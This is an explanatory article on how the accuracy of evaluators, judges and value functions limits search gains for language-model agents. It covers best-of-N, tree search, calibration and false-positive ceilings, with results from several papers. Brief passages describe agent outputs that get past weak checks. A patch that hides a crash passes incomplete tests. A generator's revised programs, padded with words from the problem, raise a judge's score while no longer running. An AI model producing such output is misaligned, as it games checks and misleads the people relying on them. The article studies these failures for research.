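# How evaluator quality limits the gains from search in language-model agents

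## What is an evaluator, and how is its accuracy measured?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task one action at a time in an environment such as a command line, a web browser or a code repository. The model samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The risk of failure grows with the length of the task. An agent that gets each decision right 80% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish a ten-step task about 11% of the time, according to the formula in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025).

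Search uses this variation by generating several alternatives, either single actions or whole attempts, and keeping the one that looks best. The generator is the model or agent that proposes the alternatives. The evaluator is whatever scores them, or accepts and rejects them. The search breadth is the number of alternatives compared.

### Where the evaluator acts

A small repair job might involve a function in a Python library that calculates a person's next birthday but crashes for anyone born on 29 February. The agent gets the bug report and a copy of the repository. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark used throughout this literature, consists of 500 repair tasks on real repositories and scores each repair with tests that the agent never sees.

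*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for the agent's loop. The context starts with the system instruction and the task description. The generator reads the context and outputs an action, such as opening a file, editing a line or running a script. The environment executes the action and returns an observation, and the program appends both to the context. The loop ends when the agent submits a solution, runs out of time or fills its context. The sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory, or a partial trajectory if the attempt is unfinished.

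An evaluator can choose the agent's next action at every turn. Suppose the agent has found the line that crashes, and the generator proposes four continuations: wrap the line in a handler that hides the error, substitute 28 February in ordinary years, read the existing tests, or rerun the crashing example. In the method that Zainullina and colleagues call 1-step lookahead, a trained model scores each candidate and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one. Bhandari and colleagues instead show the whole list to a second language model and ask for the index of the best. In both methods, the other three actions never run. The evaluator has to judge each proposal from its text and the history so far, before its effects are known, and a wrong choice affects the rest of the attempt.

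Tree search keeps several partial trajectories alive and uses the evaluator to decide which to extend. One branch of the birthday repair might begin with the error handler and another with the date substitution. In LATS, the agent tree search of Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, the program walks down the tree and at each level takes the child node *s* with the highest value of

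V(s) + w · √( ln N(parent) / N(s) )

V(s) is the current estimate of how promising the branch is, N is the number of visits, and *w* sets the weight on exploration. The second term grows when the search passes over a branch, so a poor early score delays further visits to that branch but doesn't rule them out. When an attempt ends, the program averages the outcome into the value of every node along the path.

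All this assumes the agent can return to an earlier state. That is trivial for pure text, since the program only has to restore the old context. It is harder for a software container. Zainullina and colleagues argue that no one can reliably save and restore a container with its background processes intact, and that replaying the same commands may produce a different state. Some coding agents replay their commands anyway. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents based on their source code, describes one, DARS-Agent, that resets its container at each branch point and repeats every action from the root.

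The simplest place for an evaluator is at the end, in what is called best-of-N selection. The agent makes N complete attempts at the birthday repair, the evaluator scores all N patches, and the agent submits the one with the highest score. This requires no rewinding, but it requires N copies of the environment, and Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own machine has only one. A single system can also use evaluators at two of these points. Moatless Tools, another agent in the *Inside the Scaffold* taxonomy, guides its tree search with reward values from −100 to +100, then uses a separate discriminator to pick among the finished trajectories.

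### Kinds of evaluator

A value function takes a partial trajectory and predicts the final reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for delay, that prediction is the probability that the attempt will succeed. An action-value function, or critic, instead scores a proposed action in a given state. Both depend on which generator continues the attempt. A half-finished patch that a strong model would complete seven times in ten might be nearly hopeless for a weak one. Zainullina and colleagues therefore trained their critics on trajectories from their own agents, labelled 1 if the patch solved the issue and 0 if it did not. It is a textbook result of reinforcement learning that always taking the highest-valued action never lowers expected success if the critic is exact and the agent can choose among all actions, but real critics only estimate these values.

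A process reward model scores an intermediate step for correctness. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with value functions because both can guide a search before the attempt ends. Their scores can still differ, since a step such as reading the existing tests can be sound even in an attempt that is going to fail.

An outcome reward model scores only the finished attempt. One example for coding agents is SWE-RM (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which reads a full trajectory and outputs a single token, YES for resolved or NO for unresolved. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it lies between 0 and 1.

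A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions to grade, and it needs no training. In *SWE-Search* (2024), for example, the judge rates how well a code-search action served the task with an integer from −100 to 100, and the prompt defines each band of the scale. LATS uses the generator as the judge. It combines the judge's score with a second score that favours actions the generator sampled repeatedly from the same state, on the theory that repeated answers are more often right.

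Unit tests run the code and compare its behaviour with what the test's author expected, but only for the cases the author wrote down. If no test for the birthday function uses 29 February, the patch that merely hides the error will pass.

The oracle signal is the benchmark's own success check, used as the evaluator. Deployed agents normally lack such a check, so search results that depend on one should be read with care, but it is easy to miss which results do. Zhou and colleagues report results with and without an oracle signal. For programming problems, a language model wrote four tests per problem, and the share of tests passed guided the search. The real test suite was used only to grade the final choice. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the environment told the agent during the search whether its answer was right. The researchers say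 they chose this set-up to see how well an agent uses good feedback.

Test suites differ in how close they come to being an oracle. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares selecting answers by a coding benchmark's public tests, by its private tests, and by both together. The combined set also defines a correct answer, so it is an oracle.

### A correct attempt must exist, and the evaluator must pick it

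Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the success of any such system as a product: the probability that a correct candidate exists, times the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. The first factor, taken over a whole benchmark, is coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of the N attempts is correct. Many papers call it pass@N. (The word has other uses. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) it means the share of candidates that an evaluator accepts.)

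If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, coverage after N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A benchmark's coverage also depends on how *p* varies between tasks, so the average *p* is not enough to calculate it. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. With the actual per-problem rates, coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

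Selected success is the share of tasks for which the attempt actually submitted is correct. It cannot exceed coverage, and it equals coverage when the evaluator is the oracle, which takes a correct attempt whenever one is there. The distance between a single attempt and the oracle is therefore what sampling has put on offer, and gap recovered is the fraction of it that a real evaluator collects:

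gap recovered = (selected success − single-attempt success) / (oracle-selected success − single-attempt success)

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano et al., 2026) reports an example from SWE-benchVerified. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of tasks. At least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0% of tasks, and when language-model judges selected among the eight, the system solved 76.4%. The judges therefore recovered 9.4 of the 12.0 percentage points that selection could have gained, or 78.3%. Of the tasks the system still missed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight attempts, and 11% had one that the judges did not select.

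Gap recovered is a ratio, so it can mislead when the gap is small. An evaluator that recovers 90% of a two-point gap adds less than one that recovers 30% of a twenty-point gap. The ratio is negative when the evaluator picks worse than chance.

### Measures of ranking

Selected success mixes the evaluator's quality with the generator's. Several other measures try to isolate the evaluator, and they answer different practical questions.

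Pairwise accuracy, the most direct measure, is how often an evaluator scores a correct attempt above a wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give ties half credit, so a judge that ties on half of all pairs and is right on 80% of the rest scores 65%. Pairwise accuracy is the measure to use when the system has to choose which of two candidates to keep.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the same thing over a whole set of scores. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. When all tasks are pooled, giving high scores to attempts at easy tasks raises an evaluator's AUC but doesn't help it choose among eight patches for the same bug. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar measured a pooled AUC of 0.79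 and a within-task AUC of 0.75. The within-task figure is the relevant one for search, while the pooled figure is more useful for deciding which tasks to send to a human.

Best-of-N selection uses only the highest-scoring candidate. If an evaluator scores one correct patch above nine of ten wrong ones, its pairwise accuracy is 90%, but the agent still submits a wrong patch. Top-1 hit rate (Hit@1) measures how often the highest-scoring candidate in a batch is correct. It is the metric to use when deciding whether to deploy a given generator and evaluator together.

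Hit rate, which measures how often the evaluator's top choice is correct, depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to judge database queries written by a smaller model. The evaluator's pairwise accuracy was almost the same on two benchmarks, 76.5% on Spider and 76.2% on Bird, but its hit rate was 63.0% on Spider and 20.3% on Bird. The generator is the more likely explanation for this difference. The paper also reports mean reciprocal rank, which gives half credit when the highest-ranked correct query comes second, a third when it comes third, and so on. On Bird that figure was only 23.0%, so few batches can have had a correct query ranked just below the top, and most probably had none.

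### Measures of acceptance

Tests and many judges accept or reject each attempt instead of ranking attempts. The true-positive rate is the share of correct attempts that the evaluator accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. A stricter acceptance threshold generally lowers both rates, so both are needed to decide how strict to be. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because, if 80 of 100 attempts are wrong, an evaluator that rejects everything is 80% accurate but useless. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check agents' work, instead adds the true-positive rate to the true-negative rate (the share of wrong attempts rejected) and subtracts 100, so an evaluator that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

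Someone about to merge an accepted patch wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, measures this. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts are correct, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 18 of the 20 correct attempts and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so its precision is 18/26, or 69%. The table shows results for the same evaluator with generators of different quality, using average counts.

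| Correct attempts per 100 | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |

Nothing about the evaluator changes from row to row. On the *VerifierBench* scale it would score 80 in all four. Precision collapses because wrong attempts become so numerous that a tenth of them outnumbers nearly all of the correct ones. In symbols, with *p* the chance that an attempt is correct,

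precision = TPR · p / ( TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) )

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. A precision figure from an easy benchmark therefore does not carry over to a hard one, even if both rates do. Precision is also, in Iyengar's analysis, the ceiling that success on a task approaches as attempts multiply, when the agent submits an accepted attempt at random. On hard tasks the lever that matters is the false-positive rate. In the bottom row, accepting every correct attempt instead of 90% of them would lift precision from about 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would lift it to 48%.

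### Calibration

An evaluator is calibrated if its scores match the actual success rates. For example, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 should be correct. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort attempts into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. An ECE of zero means that the average score equals the success rate in every bin.

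Best-of-N on a single task does not need calibration, because halving every score does not change which candidate ranks first. Calibration matters when an agent relies on the value of a score rather than its rank, for instance to decide whether to stop searching, whether to submit anything, or which of two different tasks to attempt next. Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. *E-valuator* (2025) reports an evaluator on MATH with an AUC of 0.692 and a calibration error of 0.184, and one on the easier GSM8K problems with a lower AUC (0.602) but a calibration error of only 0.053.

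Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models for coding agents that improved best-of-N selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The models' AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had about three times the calibration error of the other. The team then used each model as the reward in reinforcement learning, where every score affects training, not just the top one. The agent improved steadily with the better-calibrated model, but training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

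## Do search gains rise when only the evaluator improves?

A fair test changes only the evaluator and keeps the generator, tasks and search procedure fixed. Comparing published agents does not isolate the evaluator's effect, because a team with a better evaluator usually has a better generator too. Researchers have tried to isolate it in tests on database queries, web browsing and command-line work. Success rates rose as the evaluator improved in nearly all of these tests, but the size of the gain varied, and in some tests other things changed along with the evaluator's accuracy.

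### Setting the accuracy by hand

In 2024, Chen and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these tests. They used CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight coding model, as the generator throughout. It wrote SQL queries for 400 questions from Spider and 300 from Bird, and short Python programs for 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

The researchers created evaluators of chosen accuracy by adding errors to an oracle's scores. For a word problem, the oracle score *s* depended on whether the program produced the right answer. For a query, it measured how much the first five rows of the result overlapped with those of the reference query. Each time the evaluator scored a candidate, it randomly returned either *s* or the inverted score 1 − *s*. A threshold τ set the odds, so at τ = 0.9 about one score in ten was inverted.

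The team used this evaluator in three search procedures. Re-ranking (best-of-N selection) picks the highest-scoring of five complete programs. Iterative correction has the generator revise the best candidate and repeats this for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds a program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time, always extending the partial program with the highest score.

Re-ranking improved roughly linearly as τ rose. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect. Tree search did worse than both at τ = 0.8 and below, then improved sharply at 0.9 and started to overtake them. On the two database benchmarks, all three procedures needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy generation, in which the model writes out its most probable query without any search.

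Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search reached only 29.3% on Bird, compared with 32.7% for iterative correction, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Tree search missed 25 questions that iterative correction answered correctly. In 12 of them, it had several partial queries with identical scores and extended the wrong one. The evaluator gives credit only for correct results, so such ties are common early on, when no completion has yet produced a correct query and every branch, promising or not, scores 0.

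### Why tree search needs a more accurate evaluator

The reason is how this tree search scores a new clause. The generator completes the query several times from that point, the evaluator scores each completion, and the clause receives the highest score. This works with an exact evaluator because a single correct completion proves that the clause can lead to a correct query. With a noisy evaluator, the highest score tends to go to a completion that the evaluator has mistakenly overrated.

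Suppose a clause is a dead end, meaning all five of its completions are wrong, and the evaluator inverts each score with an independent 10% chance. The chance that it inverts at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the dead end would then look perfect to the agent. If the evaluator's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the chance would be 67%.

Re-ranking also takes a maximum, but only once per task, over finished programs, while tree search takes one at every clause. The table compares them in a simple model with scores of 0 or 1 and random tie-breaking. In the re-ranking column, one of five finished programs is correct. In the tree-search column, the agent has to choose between a dead end and a viable clause three times in a row. Each viable clause has five completions, one of which is correct.

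| τ | Dead end gets the top score | Re-ranking picks the correct program | Tree search makes all three choices correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 67% | 55% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 87% | 65% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The re-ranking column is nearly linear and the tree-search column curves upwards, as in the experiment. The model puts the steepest part of the curve closer to 1 than Chen and colleagues found, so it explains the shape better than the exact numbers. It also leaves out returns to an abandoned clause, though the researchers found that tree search hardly explored alternatives once a wrong partial program had received a high score.

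### The same test with real judges

Simulated mistakes are random, whereas a real judge may get the same sort of query wrong every time. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the pairwise accuracy of real language-model judges. GPT-4-Turbo scored about 76% on the two database benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and 93.8% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.0% on Spider, 64.3% on Bird and 72.1% on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B, judging its own programs, scored 49.4% on Bird, which is close to chance.

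These percentages are on a different scale from τ. If all scores are 0 or 1, a simulated evaluator with τ = 0.9 scores the correct program strictly above the wrong one in only 81% of pairs, ties them in 18%, and reverses them in 1%. A real judge that outputs a probability rarely ties, so when GPT-4-Turbo misses nearly a quarter of pairs on Spider, most of those misses are probably reversals. Two evaluators with similar pairwise accuracy can therefore harm search by very different amounts.

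The researchers then gave the judges more evidence. They had looked at 50 pairs of Bird queries that CodeLlama-13B ranked wrongly, and in half of them it preferred a query that would not run. The improved evaluator ran every query first, gave a score of 0 to any that failed, and showed the judge the first five rows of the result. The table gives the percentages before and after this change. "Tuned CodeLlama" is a version of CodeLlama-13B that the researchers trained to tell correct programs from wrong ones. For the improved evaluator, its training data included the execution results.

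| Benchmark and judge | Pairwise accuracy | Success with re-ranking | Success with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, CodeLlama | 58.2 → 83.6 | 57.5 → 65.5 | 55.5 → 62.5 |
| Spider, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 → 90.0 | 58.3 → 67.0 | 56.2 → 66.0 |
| Spider, tuned CodeLlama | 69.7 → 88.5 | 61.5 → 70.3 | 56.0 → 67.5 |
| Bird, CodeLlama | 49.4 → 79.6 | 13.3 → 21.0 | 13.3 → 22.7 |
| Bird, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.3 → 89.2 | 18.0 → 22.3 | 14.0 → 22.7 |
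| Bird, tuned CodeLlama | 62.1 → 85.1 | 14.3 → 23.7 | 13.0 → 21.7 |

Every figure rose with the improved judges. This is probably the best evidence in the literature that search succeeds more often when the evaluator is more accurate but still makes realistic mistakes. The generator did not change, and in the rows for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the untuned CodeLlama, neither did the language model inside the judge. Before the improvement, search with any of the three judges did worse on Spider than greedy generation (62.3%). Afterwards, re-ranking with the tuned judge reached 70.3%, compared with 71.0% with the oracle, which closed about 92% of the gap between greedy generation and the oracle.

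Pairwise accuracy still did not predict success exactly. On Spider, the improved GPT-3.5-Turbo was slightly more accurate than the tuned CodeLlama (90.0% against 88.5%), but re-ranking with it solved 3.3 percentage points fewer questions. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed collection of programs, whereas a search keeps producing new ones for the evaluator to judge.

Improving the evaluator helped most on GSM8K. When the generator had to revise its own program, it often copied the program and added an explanation in English. The explanation repeated words from the problem, which raised the judge's score, but the result no longer ran as Python. With CodeLlama-13B as the judge, iterative correction solved 10.2% of problems, while greedy generation solved 39.4%. With the improved version of the same judge, iterative correction solved 42.2%.

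### Swapping the value function of a web agent

Unlike a query writer's evaluator, a web agent's evaluator can look at a page after each action and has to judge whether the agent is making progress. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built a search with this kind of evaluator for VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on working copies of a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The generator was GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, which saw screenshots with every clickable element marked.

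From the current page, the agent tries up to five different actions and puts the resulting pages in a queue. The value function then scores the most promising page in the queue, and the agent tries up to five actions from there. This repeats until a page scores above a threshold or the agent has examined 20 pages. Then the agent goes to the best page found. To go back to an earlier page, the program resets the website and repeats the actions that led there.

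The value function is a prompted model. It takes the task, the screenshots so far, the previous actions and the page address as input, and classifies the task as complete (1 point), incomplete but on track (0.5) or failed (0). Koh and colleagues sampled this classification 20 times and averaged the scores. On a subset of 200 tasks, they kept GPT-4o as the generator and varied the value function.

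| Value function | Success | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, asked once | 28.5% | 21% |
| LLaVA, average of 20 answers | 30.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 answers | 32.5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 answers | 37.0% | 66% |
| Benchmark's own success check | 43.5% | 100% |

As an evaluator, LLaVA did about as well as GPT-4o asked once, even though LLaVA is a smaller open-weight model and could see only the latest screenshot. A single answer can take only three values, so many pages tie, and one unlucky answer can misdirect the search. An average of 20 answers can take 41 values. Averaging can cancel only mistakes that vary between answers, so repeated judging will not always help this much.

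With 200 tasks, the standard error on a success rate of 37.0% is about 3.4 percentage points. If we treat the rows as independent samples, the gain from no search to the best judge is 2.7 standard errors, which would be unlikely by chance alone. The gap between the best judge and the success check is only 1.3 standard errors. LLaVA and GPT-4o asked once differ by three tasks. A paired comparison would probably be more precise because all the rows use the same tasks, but the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

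The last row of the table is also doubtful as an upper limit. The benchmark's check returns 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, so a shopping agent one click from finishing gets the same 0 as an agent lost in the wrong department. The search can use this check to decide exactly when to stop, but not to choose which page to explore next, much like the oracle that left Chen and colleagues' tree search with ties. A judge that reliably recognised both success and partial progress might beat 43.5%. The 66% in the table is the share of the gain that this particular signal delivered, and the true headroom could be larger.

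### When the evaluator sees a prediction

Going back to an earlier page is slow, and on a live website it may be impossible. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, avoided going back by predicting the effect of each action. For every candidate action, a trained model writes a short description of what would change on the page. A value function scores each description, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring action.

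The two value functions compared in the paper performed about equally well. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, success on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, was 9.4% without selection, 12.7% when a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored the predictions, and 13.5% when a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored them. The 0.8-point difference between the two evaluators amounts to six or seven tasks, about half a standard error. The result suggests that a small trained model can replace a prompted commercial one, but it provides little evidence about accuracy because the paper does not compare how accurately the two models score.

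Changing the value function's input mattered more. In a separate test on 200 WebArena tasks, success was 18.0% when the value function received only the current page and the proposed action, and 22.0% when it also received the trained model's description of the next page. Success was 17.5% when Chae and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a prompted GPT-4o-mini, and 14.5% when they trained a predictor to write out the whole next page. None of these gaps is conclusive with so few tasks, but the ordering makes sense because a bad forecast can make the evaluator less accurate than it would be with no forecast.

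A preliminary experiment in the same paper tested judging directly by asking GPT-4o to identify which of ten candidate actions a human had chosen. It got 53% right when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the actual page each action would lead to. As with the database queries, better evidence can greatly improve an evaluator without any change to the model.

### Stronger models as evaluators for terminal agents

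Both 2024 web papers used agents that failed most of their tasks. Newer work has repeated the comparison with more capable command-line agents. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) used the same generator throughout, TMAX-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. At each turn the model proposed up to eight commands, an evaluator chose one, and only that command ran. The tests used TerminalBench-Lite, with three runs per task. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 98 tasks, so one task is worth about one percentage point.

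| Evaluator choosing among eight commands | Average success per run |
|---|---|
| None (one command per turn) | 50.00% |
| TMAX-9B, shown all eight at once | 51.02% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing them two at a time | 54.76% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, two at a time | 57.14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shown all eight at once | 68.03% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two evaluators that saw all eight commands at once, because they differ only in the model. Replacing TMAX-9B with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model, raised success by 17 points. Widening the search from four commands to eight also helped more with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding 3.4 points compared with 1.7 for TMAX-9B, although gains this small could be noise.

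Bhandari and colleagues independently tested the same idea with larger models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The generator was either Qwen3.6-35B or K2-Horizon-375B, and the evaluator was either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The percentages in the table are averages across the two evaluators, with four runs per task.

| Generator | No selection | Best of 4 per turn | Best of 8 per turn |
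|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

Solving one more task in every run adds 1.1 points here, so K2-Horizon's gain is equivalent to three or four tasks and Qwen's to between five and seven. Each attempt used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens.

The row without selection can stand in for a bad evaluator, which this experiment doesn't include. The candidates are independent samples from the same model, so picking one at random is equivalent to sampling once. In effect, the table compares a random evaluator with a strong one.

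### Judgement or borrowed knowledge?

Strong evaluators pose a problem because they can also do the tasks. Bhandari and colleagues report that Kimi-K3 solves about 88% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 by itself and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solves 82% or 90%, depending on the passage. Both rates are well above those of the two generators. Such an evaluator might work out its own solution and choose the candidate closest to it. The agent would improve, but part of the improvement would come from the evaluator's knowledge of the task rather than its skill at comparing options. The researchers did not test an evaluator weaker than the generator, and they say they cannot tell how far the evaluator's ability limits the gains.

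The evaluator can give the generator only limited help, because it returns just the number of its chosen candidate and the generator never sees its reasons. A choice among eight options carries at most three bits of information, so an attempt of 34 turns, the average for Qwen with eight candidates, carries at most about 100 bits. That is far too little to specify a program but plenty to steer an agent away from several mistakes.

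One of their case studies shows this steering. The task was to split a dataset so that no directory held more than 30 files or folders. Without selection, Qwen put 330 pieces into a single directory in three of four runs. With selection, Kimi-K3 rejected a script that would have left 30 folders and an extra file in the top directory, and chose one that kept to the limit at every level. In a case like this, it is difficult to tell whether the choice came from good judgement or simply from a better understanding of the task than Qwen had.

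The better evaluator still made mistakes. In another task, the agent had to merge user records and label conflicting values "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Five of the eight candidates wrote a script with the right labels but did not run it. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that both wrote and ran its script but used the labels "a", "b" and "c". The attempt failed, although Qwen had passed the same task in all four runs without help.

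The gains for K2-Horizon may have had little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones. Its share of wrong submissions barely changed, from 20.2% without selection to 20.9% with eight candidates, while the share of attempts that ran out of context fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. Both evaluators favoured commands that edited or tested something over commands that only read files, and attempts took 40% to 50% fewer turns. For Qwen, the share of wrong submissions did fall, from 44.9% to 34.6%.

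Making the generator its own evaluator removes the borrowed knowledge. Kang and colleagues did this with TMAX-9B, which gained 4.8 points by comparing its own commands in pairs. They also tested Nemotron3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its success rate rose from 50.9% to 56.2% with no stronger model involved, so some of the benefit of selection comes from judgement alone. This gain is similar to those Bhandari and colleagues got from stronger evaluators, although the generators and the software around them were different.

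It is harder to say how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point gain over no selection came from judgement. Kang and colleagues trained a copy of TMAX-9B on 117,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons and used the copy only as an evaluator. The copy agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about the best command in 57.8% of situations, up from 38.5% before training, but success rose by only 2.4 points over the untrained version. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the training brought no improvement. About two-thirds of the copy's remaining clear mistakes concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. An evaluator needs this kind of knowledge to judge a command before it runs, so it may not be possible to separate judgement from knowledge completely.

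### What the swaps establish, and why 90% is not a general threshold

When two runs of an experiment differ only in the evaluator, the evaluator caused any reliable difference in success. Most of these experiments support such an effect, but not all of them show that accuracy was the cause, because replacing one model with another also changes the evaluator's knowledge of the task, its bias toward quick action and how often its scores tie. Chen and colleagues' simulation changes only accuracy, but its mistakes are artificial. Their test with executed queries has realistic mistakes and uses the same model for two of its three judges, and its results agree with the simulation's.

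The 90% figure also comes from the simulation. Chen and colleagues conclude that tree search and iterative correction need an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy to improve decently on re-ranking. This threshold applies only to gains over re-ranking, which itself beat greedy generation on Spider with a judge that ranked 83.6% of pairs correctly.

For an agent that picks one action per turn, Bhandari and colleagues derive what the evaluator has to achieve. Let *g* be the amount by which the best of the N candidates beats the generator's average action, measured in expected final reward. Let *ε* be the amount by which the chosen candidate falls short of the best. Then

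gain from selection = average of (g − ε) / (1 − γ)

where γ is a discount factor just below 1 and the average runs over the situations that the agent meets when it uses selection. A random choice makes *ε* equal to *g* on average, so the gain is zero. Any evaluator that chooses better than chance across those situations will raise the expected reward. No particular accuracy is necessary, and a few expensive mistakes can outweigh many cheap successes. Chen and colleagues' re-ranking needed a τ of about 0.8 on database queries because it had to beat the model's most probable answer, which is a tougher opponent than a random sample.

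The evaluator accuracy threshold for tree search depends on details such as how the search combines scores. Suppose a viable clause has three correct completions out of five, a dead end has none, and the evaluator inverts one score in ten. If the search gives each clause its highest completion score, it chooses the viable clause 79% of the time. If it averages the scores, as LATS does, it chooses the viable clause 98% of the time with the same evaluator.

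The 90% threshold doesn't hold reliably for real judges either. On Spider, the improved GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked 90.0% of pairs correctly, but tree search with it still solved slightly fewer questions than re-ranking, 66.0% against 67.0%. GPT-4-Turbo, at 93.8% on GSM8K, would have been a better test, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full search experiments because of its cost. On web tasks, Koh and colleagues found that tree search reached 37.0% success, while choosing among complete attempts with the same GPT-4o judge levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Their judge was shown the page that each action had produced, and the agent could still back out of a bad choice.

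## Why do wrong answers that pass the evaluator limit wider search?

Generating more attempts gives an agent more chances to find a correct one, but it also produces more wrong attempts, some of which will pass any imperfect evaluator. This hardly matters when the agent makes two or three attempts, because it mostly fails when none of them is correct. With fifty attempts, there is often a correct one, and many of the remaining failures happen because the agent submits a wrong one instead.

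### The ceiling on accept/reject selection

Suppose an agent makes *N* independent attempts at one task. The evaluator passes or rejects each one, and the agent submits one of the passing attempts at random, or nothing if none pass. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The chance that an attempt is correct and passes is *a* = *tp*. The chance that an attempt passes is *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

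Iyengar derives the success rate from a simple equivalence. Picking a random accepted attempt is the same as shuffling the attempts and submitting the first one that passes. The chance that the first k − 1 attempts fail the check and attempt *k* is correct and passes is a(1 − s)^(k−1). Adding these up for all N attempts gives selected success:

S_N = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

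The factor in brackets is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the evaluator's precision on this task. It doesn't depend on N, so selected success levels off at a/s as the number of attempts increases.

The table uses a solve rate of 0.2, a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The third column shows how the same agent would do if no wrong attempt passed.

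| Attempts | Coverage | Selected success, f = 0 | Selected success, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The ceiling on the agent's success rate is the 69% precision calculated earlier for these rates, and the agent nearly reaches it after 20 attempts. False positives lower the success rate by about one percentage point at two attempts, 20 points at ten and 29 points at twenty. The loss from rejecting correct attempts shrinks over the same range. Without false positives, rejecting a correct attempt would only delay success, because the agent would eventually produce another correct one, but with them the delay gives the evaluator more chances to accept a wrong attempt. Halving the true-positive rate from 0.9 to 0.45 would lower the ceiling from 69% to 53%, as would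 doubling the false-positive rate.

When an agent makes a single attempt, filtering can only lower its solve rate, because it has no other answer to submit if the evaluator rejects the first. Iyengar found this with a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 32.5% of issues when it always submitted its one patch, and 25.1% when it submitted the patch only if a language-model evaluator gave it a score of at least 0.5.

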